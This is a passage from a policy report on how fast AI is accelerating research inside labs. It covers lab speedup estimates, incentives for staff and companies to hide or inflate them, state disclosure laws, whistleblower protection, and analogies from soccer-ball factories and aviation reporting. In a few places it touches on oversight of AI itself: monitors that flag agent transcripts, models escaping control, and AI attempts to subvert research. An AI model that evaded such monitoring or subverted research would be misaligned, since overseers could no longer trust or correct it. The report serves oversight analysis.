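| Code merged per engineer | 8 | Anthropic's count for the second quarter of 2026 |
| Output per researcher | 4 | Median of 130 staff estimates, March 2026 |
| Pace of research | 2.15 | Redwood Research's estimate if staff are four times as fast |
| Overall AI progress | 1.75 | Redwood Research's estimate on the same assumption |

The multiple shrinks at each step because coding is only part of the job, experiments need compute, and faster researchers do not make training runs larger. Anthropic has also found that its staff now produce code faster than colleagues can review it.

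Anthropic could still be above the threshold. With Redwood Research's higher labour exponent of 0.7, a fourfold increase in staff productivity would make research about 2.6 times as fast, and overall progress might well have doubled.

Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version of the Risk Report than in the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

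METR was right about this. If a company's best estimate is 1.9 and its uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, there is a 37% chance that the true figure is above the threshold of 2. The company leaves out that chance if it tells the public only that the threshold has "not yet" been reached.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

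METR also measured acceleration without relying on researchers' self-reports. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how quickly Anthropic's models were improving on an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It also reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from every developer gave 1.4.

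The cause matters for the threshold because a company can also speed up by hiring people or buying more machines. Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), which is below 2 but well within the range of uncertainty. Outsiders cannot check this judgment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

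Benchmark scores are a late warning sign because researchers must make their discoveries and use them to train a model before anyone can test it. Staff polls and agent logs can reveal a change earlier, but they are easier to misinterpret. The delay in benchmark scores may be why Anthropic based its November announcement that it had met the threshold partly on models it expected to have.

A model can speed up research without replacing researchers. METR (2026) was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. If a rule considered only full automation, a lab could double its pace of research without triggering any response.

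### Whether lab staff hide automation

There appears to be no direct evidence on whether staff at AI labs hide automation from their employer. No lab has published a list experiment on this, or compared what researchers told their managers about a project with the logs of the agents that worked on it. Any answer therefore has to be inferred from staff incentives and the records labs keep.

Lab staff have less reason than most workers to hide their AI use, because their employer makes the tools and wants staff to use them, and nearly all of their colleagues do. Some are open about it. One engineer whom Anthropic interviewed in 2025 had built a complex interface, and told the impressed designers that Claude had done it. Another employee said in an internal discussion that they hadn't written any code for about five months. A third said Claude had finished a piece of research over one or two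 days with "pretty minimal help from me".

Anthropic published that last remark, which in an ordinary office might lead a manager to question whether the employee was still needed. But these quotations are a selected sample, and it would not include people who conceal automation.

Lab staff would also find it hard to hide their use of AI from the records. OpenAI can rank its researchers by how much agent processing they use each day. Anthropic has Claude judge whether staff's coding sessions succeeded, and it analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026. Its monitoring system flags about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for a further check, and sends about 50 of the most serious to human reviewers. Anthropic also has an "AI R&D Intel team", and METR (2026) interviewed one of its members while evaluating Claude Mythos 5.1. Few ordinary firms have anything similar, and their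 logs often miss chatbot use on staff's own phones.

However, these systems are better at detecting dangerous agents than at detecting idle researchers, because they do not show what a researcher does once an agent has finished. In its 2025 study, Anthropic said it could not tell where the time that staff reported saving had gone. It listed more engineering, reviewing Claude's output and "activities outside of work" among the possibilities. This is the closest any lab has come to publicly acknowledging the problem, but it is not evidence of concealment.

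Some lab employees have a motive to hide the time they save. In the same study, several wondered whether they might eventually automate themselves out of a job. By 2026 one employee described days when it felt as if "everything is automated and better and faster than I ever will be". Someone who feels like this might not want to tell a manager that a week's work now takes two days. Saying so could also lead to higher targets at a company that is racing its competitors. But many researchers care about the results and would rather use the free days for another experiment than keep them for themselves.

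Lab employees may have a motive to understate what a model can do when their company asks them. If they say it could replace an entry-level researcher, the lab might tighten safeguards or delay the release. An employee who wants the release to go ahead, or who owns shares in the company, therefore has a reason to say it could not. Staff polls at ordinary firms would rarely create this incentive. There is no evidence that it affected answers in the survey of 16 people.

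Hidden use of AI is therefore probably rare at the labs. Hidden time savings are possible, and nobody knows how common they are, but they would have to be very common to change the estimated research speedup much. Suppose AI makes every researcher 2.7 times as productive, but one in ten secretly keeps all the saved time and produces no more than before. Average output would rise by a factor of 2.53 instead of 2.7. With compute fixed, Greenblatt's rule would then give a research speedup of 1.67 instead of 1.73, a small difference compared with METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9, most of which comes from how analysts choose to interpret the benchmarks.

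## What governments and the public can find out about a lab's acceleration

Even a lab that knows exactly how much AI has sped up its research can publish a lower figure, a higher one or nothing. Outsiders depend almost entirely on these voluntary releases, which CSET describes as patchy. Companies often have little reason to spend much on collecting the data, and what they do collect may be commercially sensitive. They may also share it selectively to support a story that suits them.

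### Why a company might understate its acceleration

How a lab uses its models in its research can be a trade secret, since rivals could copy whatever worked. This may explain Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment, but outsiders can't tell whether a given redaction protects a method or hides an unfavorable number.

A company might also play down its acceleration to avoid government intervention, as Chan and colleagues suggest. In June 2024, a group of current and former OpenAI employees wrote an open letter about AI companies' financial incentives to avoid oversight and their "weak obligations" to share what they know about AI's risks. A California State Assembly committee analysis quotes the letter. It is evidence that insiders took this motive seriously, but there is no known case of a lab publishing a low speedup figure for this reason. OpenAI now asks for mandatory rules.

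The evidence is a little better for safety thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, tracks AI self-improvement as one of three dangerous areas of capability. Policies like this can require costly safeguards once a model crosses a threshold, so a lab that estimates its speedup at 1.9 when the threshold is 2 has a reason to prefer assumptions that keep the estimate below 2. The closest thing to an example is Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, in which the company expressed more doubt in private than in public about whether the speedup was below 2. But Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold, so it was not trying to hide its acceleration indefinitely.

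Companies may also worry about alarming people. Fortune reports that many AI safety experts fear recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems develop better AI systems, because it could let AI outrun human control. A company that reports rapid acceleration may be asked why it is continuing. OpenAI published its figures anyway, and admitted in the same post that it does not yet know how to reach full RSI safely. Other companies could be silent because they fear causing alarm, or because they aren't interested in measuring their acceleration.

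### Why a company might overstate it

CSET says companies may share information selectively to attract investment. Anthropic's 45-fold figure for code, for example, comes from its filing to go public. Anthropic was seeking investors, so it had little reason to choose a less flattering figure, though this one may still be accurate.

The labs also sell the tools that speed up their research. In its launch text for GPT-5.3-Codex, quoted in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, OpenAI said that Codex was accelerating the company's research projects and that many staff described their job as fundamentally different from two months earlier. Anthropic has reported that its coding agent helped security engineers solve some problems three times as fast. Customers will read both claims as recommendations. CSET, which quotes the Anthropic example, concluded from private conversations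 that heavy use inside the labs was real and not just marketing, which supports the claims about use more than the claims about speed.

Impressive figures may attract recruits too, although there is little evidence of how much this affects what labs publish. They can also help labs lobby. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer cites early evidence of research acceleration as one reason for Congress to pass federal rules before adjourning (Lehane, 2026). OpenAI wants those rules to replace state laws on the same risks.

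The same company can therefore have reasons both to exaggerate its acceleration and to understate it. It can do both without lying, for instance by telling customers how much its code output has grown and giving regulators the much smaller figure for its research speedup.

### What California requires

Of the three US state laws on the most advanced AI models, only California's is already in force. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026 (Goodwin, 2025). It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

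These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, including risk from models they use only internally, and how they review those risks before using a model extensively inside the company. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

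SB 53 also requires a public report on each new model, but only when the company deploys it, which means making it available to a third party. Giving it to outsiders mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count as deployment. A lab could therefore use a model internally to write most of its code for a year without having to publish this report.

None of these duties requires a company to report how much its research has sped up. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. Faster research is not on that list, so a company would have to discuss its acceleration only if its own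 assessment treated it as a route to one of those harms.

The public would not see an estimate even if a summary contained one. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's annual report on incidents does not cover them. The law expressly allows officials to share incident reports and whistleblowers' reports with the legislature or the federal government, but it does not expressly allow sharing the summaries. Companies may redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years.

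SB 53 is stronger against false statements. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large developer may not make one about its compliance with its own framework. For example, a large developer's framework might promise extra safeguards once AI doubles the pace of progress. The developer could be breaking the law if it said the pace had not yet doubled when its best internal estimate was 2.5 times the original pace. But the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would probably protect it if its estimate was too low because staff had hidden the time AI saves them.

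The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large. It also applies when a company breaks its own framework. This may discourage labs from putting an exact speedup threshold in their frameworks, because it is easier to prove that a company exceeded a twofold speedup than that it reached "significant acceleration".

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

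New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January 1, 2027. Governor Hochul signed an amended version, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), on March 27, 2026 (BillSponsor, *New York Senate Bill 8828*, 2026). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments align the act with California's law. The act's duties for internal models are nearly the same as California's, and neither law requires a speedup figure.

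New York gives its regulator more discretion. Any alternative schedule for the confidential summaries needs the agreement of a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which may share the summaries with other government bodies. Starting in 2028, the office's annual report can include any information the office considers relevant to the safety of these models. The office may also consider adding reporting requirements through regulation. It could therefore try to require a speedup figure without a new law, though a company might argue that the figure doesn't serve the existing law's purpose.

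A third law, in Illinois, also takes effect in January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes similar confidential summaries of risk from internal use, and annual independent audits starting in 2028. The auditors will check whether a company complies with its framework, so they would look at acceleration only where the framework makes it relevant.

The European Union's AI Act may not cover the internal models that matter most here. CSET warns that the Act might not apply to internal use outside the EU, and OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco. Some lawyers also argue that the Act's research exemption covers internal testing, as The Next Web reported in October 2026. Several US companies have signed the Act's code of practice for general-purpose models, but CSET found that the code and SB 53 do little to reveal how far AI research is automated.

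| Rule | In force in December 2026? | Models used only inside the company | Who sees the information | Speedup figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Framework must cover them; regular risk summaries | Framework is public, summaries are confidential | Not required |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Nearly the same as California | As in California, but the office may share summaries within government | Not required, though the office can consider new reporting rules |
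| Illinois, SB 315 | From January 2027 | Regular risk summaries; framework and audits from 2028 | Summaries are confidential; a redacted audit report is public | None identified |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes | May not apply to use outside the EU | Depends on whether the Act applies | None identified |

### Which figures companies could disclose

CSET's workshop listed signs of automation that companies could report. These include whom they hire, how they divide research spending between staff, compute and AI tools, and how large a task they hand over to AI. CSET suggests measuring task size by how often people step in and by the share of improvements for which an AI would deserve first authorship. The list also includes the gap between a lab's best internal model and its best public one.

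CSET marked two items as especially valuable and especially feasible to collect now: measurements of how fast training methods are improving, and researchers' own impressions. Hidden automation could badly distort researchers' impressions, but the measurements do not depend on anyone's candour. CSET also considered the gap between internal and public models easy to collect. This may be the best item to require first, because a company would only have to report dates, such as staff starting to use a model in March and customers in September. Those dates reveal little about the company's methods, and managers can report them without asking anyone how much time they saved.

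Companies could give detailed figures to the government and more general ones to the public. CSET notes that US officials could seek this information through existing voluntary partnerships with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, or compel disclosure under the Defense Production Act or a new law. Governments might have to rely on intelligence gathering for companies outside their jurisdiction.

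Some workshop participants with government experience thought strict requirements could backfire. Labs had been willing to share information informally, and a legal duty might give their lawyers more say over what they share. A fixed list of indicators could also become outdated. These are good reasons to let a regulator update the list, but weaker reasons to rely on voluntary sharing, because a company can stop just when its figures become alarming.

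Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. They suggest reporting information such as how companies use their compute, the share of research spending that goes to compute, AI's role in high-stakes decisions, and attempts by AI to subvert research. Publishing only totals would protect trade secrets, but it could hide the company that matters most. Suppose three labs each spend $10 billion on research, and compute accounts for $6 billion at two of them and $9 billion at the third. The published share would be 70%, and the public would not know that one lab had reached 90%.

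With so few companies, totals also give less privacy than they seem to. Either of the first two labs could subtract its own figures from the totals and work out that its rivals together spend 75% on compute. With only two labs, each could calculate the other's figure exactly.

### OpenAI's proposal and the bills in Congress

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) goes further than asking for risk reports. It proposes that labs share measurements of progress towards RSI with CAISI, which would develop standard measurement methods. Independent assessors would check the measurements periodically and examine powerful models in internal use. In September, OpenAI added that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track our progress toward RSI". It still wants to protect proprietary information, so how much outsiders could learn would depend on what companies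 could leave out.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that OpenAI's blueprint reads like a list of duties, though some of them depend on steps it does not spell out. This is a serious problem for measuring acceleration, because assessors cannot check a speedup until somebody has defined it. OpenAI partly concedes the point by saying that policymakers lack reliable ways to measure progress towards RSI and asking CAISI to treat the work as urgent. A government could still collect compute records and dates of internal use while researchers argue about the definition.

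The blueprint would also override state laws on the same risks, though OpenAI wants those laws to be the foundation for a federal one. In the blueprint, OpenAI asks companies to report serious incidents involving deployed models, while California's reporting system also covers incidents from internal use. By September, Lehane was also calling for companies to notify anyone whose systems a model broke into during development or evaluation.

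Members of Congress had made three major AI proposals by early December 2026, none of which is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. That would be too late to reveal how much the model had already sped up research inside the company.

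The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Enforcing such a limit would require measuring the pace of progress, though not necessarily how much AI contributed to it. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

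### What outsiders can infer without a lab's help

Outsiders can collect some evidence themselves. Chan and colleagues think that third parties could use public sources to estimate how many researchers a lab has and how it uses its compute. Release dates and benchmark scores are easier to find. Any of these measures can change for reasons unrelated to AI doing research.

The timing of a lab's releases is an ambiguous sign of how fast its research is moving. A lab whose research is twice as fast might release models twice as often, or release them at the usual rate with bigger improvements. A lab might also split one advance into several small updates, which would make its research look faster than it is. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused part of the training for its latest models after a security incident. A pause like this could delay a release even if agents were making the rest of the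 research faster.

Headcount is likely to change late, so outsiders might learn more from the mix of jobs. CSET suggests that if a lab stopped hiring junior research engineers but still wanted research scientists, it might expect to automate the engineering soon. Outsiders could see some of this in job advertisements, although a lab short of money or office space might also stop hiring juniors.

Benchmarks can measure what a model can do before anyone knows how much a company uses it. CSET sorts research tasks into four levels, from lowest to highest: software engineering, running experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting strategy. When it published the list in January 2026, it knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels. Full automation would require those skills, so the most important evidence might appear only shortly before it happened. CSET suggests tracking how quickly models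 progress through the lower levels as a partial substitute.

### Why a hidden speedup would show late

CSET considers it possible that research could accelerate enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems operate outside the company. Suppose a lab's models improve by one point a month on a benchmark index, and the public sees each advance eight months later because the lab has to train, test and launch a model first. If the pace of research doubles on January 1, the public won't see the faster improvement until September.

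The public trend does not change until September. At the end of December, the best public model is only four points above the old trend, which could easily be luck. By then the lab has done two years of research in one. Its lead over its own public models has grown from eight points to 16, even though the delay is still eight months.

The delay might grow. CSET expects that a company may keep its best model to itself for longer if internal models become an important advantage in research. If the delay in the example rose to 12 months by the end of the year, the best public model would be four points below the old trend, and outsiders would conclude that the lab had slowed down.

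### Telling AI's contribution apart from more compute

When a faster trend becomes visible, outsiders still have to work out what caused it. Suppose a lab's research pace doubles over a year in which its total compute triples. Under Greenblatt's rule, tripling research compute would by itself speed up research by a factor of 1.64. A researcher uplift of only about 1.4 would explain the rest, but so would hiring 44% more researchers, with no help from AI.

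But outsiders may know only that the lab's total compute tripled. If the lab gave 30% of its compute to research at the start of the year and 15% at the end, because it had more customers to serve, research compute grew by a factor of only 1.5 (3 × 0.15 ÷ 0.30). With the same number of researchers, uplift would then have to be about 2.5. An outsider who assumed that research compute had tripled would miss most of AI's contribution. If the lab had instead moved compute from customers to research, the same assumption would exaggerate AI's contribution.

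This is why a breakdown of compute would be so useful to a regulator, even without a speedup estimate. Voluntary reports are not always detailed enough to separate the two causes. A follow-up that OpenAI published on November 18, 2026 covers agent use, how researchers spend their time, their views on AI, code, experiments and an index of model capabilities. Those measures give outsiders more ways to spot an inconsistency, but OpenAI still chooses which ones to publish and when.

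### Whether lab staff could safely report it

An employee may know about acceleration that no outsider can detect. California's SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", defined as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety evaluator would probably qualify, but a researcher who noticed that agents were doing most of the team's work probably would not. The definition does not mention contractors or outside assessors.

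SB 53 protects covered employees when they report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not when they tell a journalist. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law's rules for developers, or that a catastrophic risk from its activities puts the public in specific and substantial danger.

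Undisclosed acceleration would not usually meet either test on its own. If a lab's research became three times as fast and the company said nothing, an employee could not point to a broken rule, because no rule requires the company to disclose the speedup. The employee would have to show that the speedup created a specific danger, such as models escaping control because safety tests could no longer keep up. A general belief that progress was too fast would probably not be enough.

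The employee would have a stronger case if the company had made a commitment. For example, its framework might require new safeguards once AI doubles the pace of progress, and the employee might see that managers have accepted an estimate that AI has sped up progress 2.5 times without adding those safeguards. Breaking the framework violates SB 53, so a covered employee could report it with protection. Misleading the public about the estimate could also be a violation. Other employees may also be protected, because the California Legislature preserved the state's general whistleblower law for staff who report violations of SB 53.

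If a covered employee sues over retaliation and shows that their report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, update the employee who made the report monthly on any investigation, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. But anonymity may be hard to keep if only a few people have seen the company's speedup estimate.

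Morrison Foerster reports that Illinois will protect the same narrow group from January 2027. New York's amended act contains no whistleblower section. CSET favours targeted protection partly because most existing laws focus on illegal conduct, so staff may stay silent about dangerous but unregulated activities. SB 53 helps when the danger is specific. A legal duty to report acceleration would help more, because hiding it would then be a violation that employees could report without having to prove it was dangerous.

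## Protection and rewards that led people to report

Whistleblower laws don't help a researcher who secretly finishes a five-day task in two days, because there is no wrongdoing to report. Getting researchers to disclose the time they saved requires changing what they lose by telling. Employers and regulators in other fields have tried payments, immunity, anonymity and organised conversations. The closest case to hidden automation comes from soccer-ball factories.

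### A month's pay in Sialkot

Sialkot, Pakistan, produces about 30 million soccer balls a year. Cutters use a press and a metal die to stamp the panels out of sheets of artificial leather. In *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017) describe a die they invented that gets more pentagons out of each sheet. It lowers a firm's total costs by about 1%, a useful saving in an industry where profit margins average 8%.

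In May 2012 the researchers gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms and showed each firm's cutter how to use it. Fifteen months later, only five of these firms had made more than 1,000 balls with it. The researchers asked 18 of the others why, and ten said the main reason was that their cutters were unwilling.

The new die slowed cutters down, at least at first. Because over 90% of firms paid cutters by the piece, they would earn less per hour while the owner saved money on leather. Some cutters responded by misleading the owner. One told his boss that the die gave only two to four extra pentagons per sheet, but privately told the research team that he could get ten to twelve.

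Atkin and colleagues use a model to explain why owners listen to cutters who have a reason to mislead them. In the model, owners and cutters both want a faster tool, and neither wants a slower one that saves nothing. They disagree only about a tool that is slower but saves leather. A cutter will call both of the slower tools bad, so the owner can't tell which kind he is hearing about. A manager has a similar problem when a worker says that AI isn't much help with the monthly report. That may be true, but a worker who has automated the report might say the same.

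In September 2013 the researchers randomly split the 31 firms still in business into two groups. They reminded every firm about the die and offered another demonstration. At each firm in one group, they also explained the conflict of interest to the owner and offered one cutter $150 and one printer $120, about a month's earnings for each. To collect all of it, the workers had to show the owner within a month that they could use the new die or print on its panels. Cutters had to get 272 pentagons from a sheet in three minutes.

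| | Payment offered | Reminder only |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 15 | 16 |
| Already using the die | 2 | 3 |
| Not yet using it | 13 | 13 |
| Of these, accepted the payment | 8 | – |
| Of these, adopted the die within six months | 5 | 0 |

If the payment had no effect and five of the 26 firms were going to adopt the die anyway, the chance that all five would be in the payment group was only about 2%. Atkin and colleagues ran a more careful version of this test and found that no other random split of the firms could have produced a larger effect. The result weakened slightly over the next six months, when one firm in the reminder group adopted the die. The payment probably worked, but with so few firms, the size of its effect is very uncertain.

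NBER's *Organizational Barriers to Adoption of New Technology* (2015), a summary for general readers, emphasises that most of the firms that accepted the payment (five out of eight) later adopted the die. Five out of 13 is the fairer figure because it includes the firms that refused the payment, which may have had less to gain from the die.

It is less clear which part of the offer worked, but better information for the owner is a more likely explanation than money to cover the cost of switching. Each firm and its workers received only $320 in total, including $50 for the owner's expenses, and the median firm stood to save $413 a month. Atkin and colleagues estimate that a subsidy of that size would have raised adoption by 1 to 10 percentage points under most assumptions, while the actual rise was 32 points. The cutter who had talked of two to four extra pentagons repeated this claim to his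 boss, then cut 275 from a sheet while the boss watched, and the firm adopted the die. The experiment can't show whether cutters would have given such demonstrations without the money.

A lab could also pay researchers for a demonstration. Paying them for every hour they said AI had saved would give them a reason to exaggerate. A researcher could prove that an experiment takes two days with an agent by repeating it while a colleague watches. But someone would still have to estimate how long it would take without the agent, whereas an owner in Sialkot could count the pentagons cut with each die.

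A month's pay would make up for a much shorter period of losses for a worker hiding automation than for the cutters. On average, cutters took 27% longer per sheet with the new die. If they spent 40% of their time on pentagons, their earnings would fall by about 10%, and a month's pay would make up for around ten months of losses. A worker whose script saves half the working week gains free time worth half their pay, so a month's pay would make up for losing only two months of that time. Even in Sialkot, one cutter turned down the offer because he expected the owner to keep all the gains, and said the money was not worth "all the tensions in future".

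### A faster tool that cutters welcomed

In 1994, firms in Sialkot started using a different die that cut two pentagons at once. It was much faster than the old one and doesn't seem to have wasted any leather. Of the 24 owners who answered a question about resistance from cutters, 23 remembered none. All 14 who could recall how quickly they adopted the die said they did so less than six months after first hearing of it. Very few owners changed how they paid their cutters, so a cutter who worked faster earned more per hour.

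AI saves labour, so it resembles this die more than the one the researchers invented. The cutters could welcome a labour-saving tool because piece rates in Sialkot rarely change, a custom that worked rather like a promise not to raise targets. When Atkin and colleagues followed wages for 13 months, 10 of 24 firms never changed the head cutter's rate, although prices rose by 8.4%. They suggest that the ratchet effect may give firms a good reason to leave rates alone.

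The same custom hindered the leather-saving die, because owners were reluctant to raise the rate for cutters who would work more slowly. Their most common stated reason was that workers would then expect extra pay in future. A promise never to change the terms of a job can therefore encourage one kind of improvement and obstruct another.

The 1994 case is weak evidence, because it relies on owners' memories of events about 20 years earlier. Nobody could have hidden the new die either, because firms all over the city were using it. The case suggests that workers accept labour-saving tools when they keep some of the benefit, but it doesn't show whether they would tell their boss about a tool they had found themselves.

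### Pilots who report their own mistakes

On December 1, 1974, an airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and narrowly survived. According to NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, that crew told their company, which warned its own pilots, but pilots at other airlines never heard about it.

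The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a programme in 1975 to collect reports of such incidents. It promised not to punish people for most of what they reported. But pilots had to send their reports to the FAA itself, which could fine them or suspend their licences, and many did not trust it. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, says the programme had received no reports after six months. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive them.

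So in April 1976 the FAA handed the job to NASA, which does aviation research but has no power to punish pilots. The new scheme was called the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, writes that the number of reports rose about tenfold. This doesn't quite fit with AOPA's account, which implies there were no reports before the change, but both describe a large increase.

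Changing who received the reports was probably a major cause, because the FAA's own programme had already offered protection from punishment. However, other things changed too. The FAA negotiated with the main pilots' and air traffic controllers' organisations, which then encouraged their members to take part. According to AOPA, a senior FAA official also insisted on strong immunity.

A pilot who makes a mistake fills in a form with a detachable strip that carries their name. A NASA analyst reads the form and may phone the pilot for more details. The analyst then removes anything that could identify the pilot, and NASA posts the strip back as proof that the pilot sent a report. After that, NASA no longer knows who sent it.

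That proof helps the pilot if the FAA hears about the mistake from somebody else. The FAA may still record a violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence if they sent the report within ten days and the violation was accidental. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or cases that reveal incompetence, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

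Reynard, who directed the system, distinguishes two protections in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*. *Use immunity* prevents the FAA from using a report against the person who wrote it. *Transactional immunity* spares that person punishment for the incident even if the FAA learns about it another way. Reynard thought a reporting scheme might conceivably succeed without transactional immunity, but never without use immunity.

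History gives some support to this view. The FAA ran a scheme for reporting near misses from 1968 to 1971. When it withdrew immunity after about a year, reports fell so sharply that it eventually abandoned the scheme. But Eisenbraun takes this account from aviation representatives who were campaigning to keep immunity, so it isn't neutral evidence.

In 1979 the FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, tried to end transactional immunity under the NASA system as well. He complained that it had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in two years, during which the FAA had completed 324. After protests, the FAA narrowed the immunity instead. A single report had previously protected everyone involved in an incident, but after the change each person had to file their own to be protected.

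Reporting grew after the immunity was narrowed. NASA had been receiving about 5,000 reports a year, and the average over the system's first 19 years was about 15,000. By April 2026 it was generally receiving more than 10,000 a month, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Air traffic also grew enormously over this period, so narrower immunity may still have discouraged some people from reporting, but the scheme clearly didn't depend on the broadest immunity.

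Pilots also found out what happened to their reports. NASA sent back a letter of thanks and its latest safety newsletter within days of receiving a report. Reynard believed most people would stop reporting if nothing seemed to come of it.

AI labs could adopt both kinds of immunity. Use immunity would stop managers from setting a researcher's targets based on what that researcher volunteers about saved time. Transactional immunity would protect a researcher who has already reported a time saving if a manager later notices it in the usage logs. An outside research body could collect the reports from several labs, remove the names and publish the general pattern.

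Removing names would protect researchers less than it protects pilots. Thousands of pilots fly the same routes, but a lab may have only one person who runs a certain kind of test, and any description of the work would identify them. Published figures could also harm the whole group. If they show that a typical experiment now takes two days instead of five, managers can raise everyone's targets without knowing who reported what.

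Pilots also give up less by reporting a mistake than workers do by revealing an automated task. The mistake is in the past, and a pilot who stays silent gains only a better chance of avoiding punishment. A worker who reveals the automation may lose free time every week. The FAA could remove the pilot's main risk by promising not to punish, but no outside body can promise that a lab won't give its researchers more work.

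A lab might prefer to run its own scheme, as many airlines do. The FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* counts 767 of these programmes at 262 operators, each run in partnership with the FAA and usually a third party such as a union. NASA warns that people may be less frank in an in-house scheme, and that a company may be tempted to suppress information that makes it look bad. An AI lab would have the same temptation if its researchers' reports implied a speedup above a safety threshold.

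### What a count of reports leaves out

The number of reports shows that people are using a scheme, but not what share of events they report. NASA says its voluntary reports are not a representative sample. If reports double from one year to the next, pilots may have become more candid or made twice as many mistakes.

Reviewers can estimate how much harm goes unreported in hospitals by looking for it in patients' medical records and then checking whether staff reported it. The inspector general of the US health department did this for patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. The 2012 results suggested that hospitals' own reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the events that harmed patients. Staff often had not realised that they should report an event, so better protection from blame would have solved only part of the problem.

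Suppose a lab introduces a reporting scheme, and the number of researchers who report large time savings rises from 50 to 200. If the lab also released a much better model that month, it could not tell how much of the increase came from greater honesty. The misunderstanding in hospitals could also arise, because a researcher who uses agents all day may not think of ordinary work as a time saving worth reporting.

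### Sales staff who shared their methods

People sometimes keep useful knowledge to themselves only because nobody asks. Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues (2020), in *Workplace Knowledge Flows*, tested this by randomly pairing sales agents at a call centre. Some pairs had short, structured meetings about how they sold, some could earn extra money by raising their joint sales, and some had both.

The meetings raised average sales by more than 15%, and the gains continued after the experiment ended. Agents with a high-performing partner improved most. Pay for joint results also raised sales, but only while it lasted, and adding it to the meetings made little difference. Sandvik and colleagues concluded that this kind of pay was neither necessary nor sufficient to get people to share what they knew.

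The sales agents were in a different situation from the workers in the Sialkot experiment, where money did appear to help. A cutter who told the truth about the die could expect to earn less. The sales agents were talking to each other instead of to an owner, and the main obstacle lay with those who needed advice. Interviewed for Freeman News' *Is working remotely an obstacle to knowledge exchange?*, Sandvik said that shared office space isn't always enough to get people talking, and that managers have to arrange these conversations deliberately.

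With little effort, a lab could have pairs of researchers spend half an hour asking each other how they use agents. This would probably work well for people who have never mentioned their methods but would answer honestly if asked. Many of the freelancers Hwang and colleagues interviewed behaved this way with their clients.

But the meetings might teach managers very little. One researcher could show another how to finish a five-day experiment in two days, and then both could keep three days a week for themselves. The time saved would double, but the lab's output would stay the same. Managers at the call centre could see the effect of its meetings in sales figures, but a lab has no equally clear measure of research. If a manager sat in on the conversations, researchers with something to hide would probably say less.

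### Companies that confess

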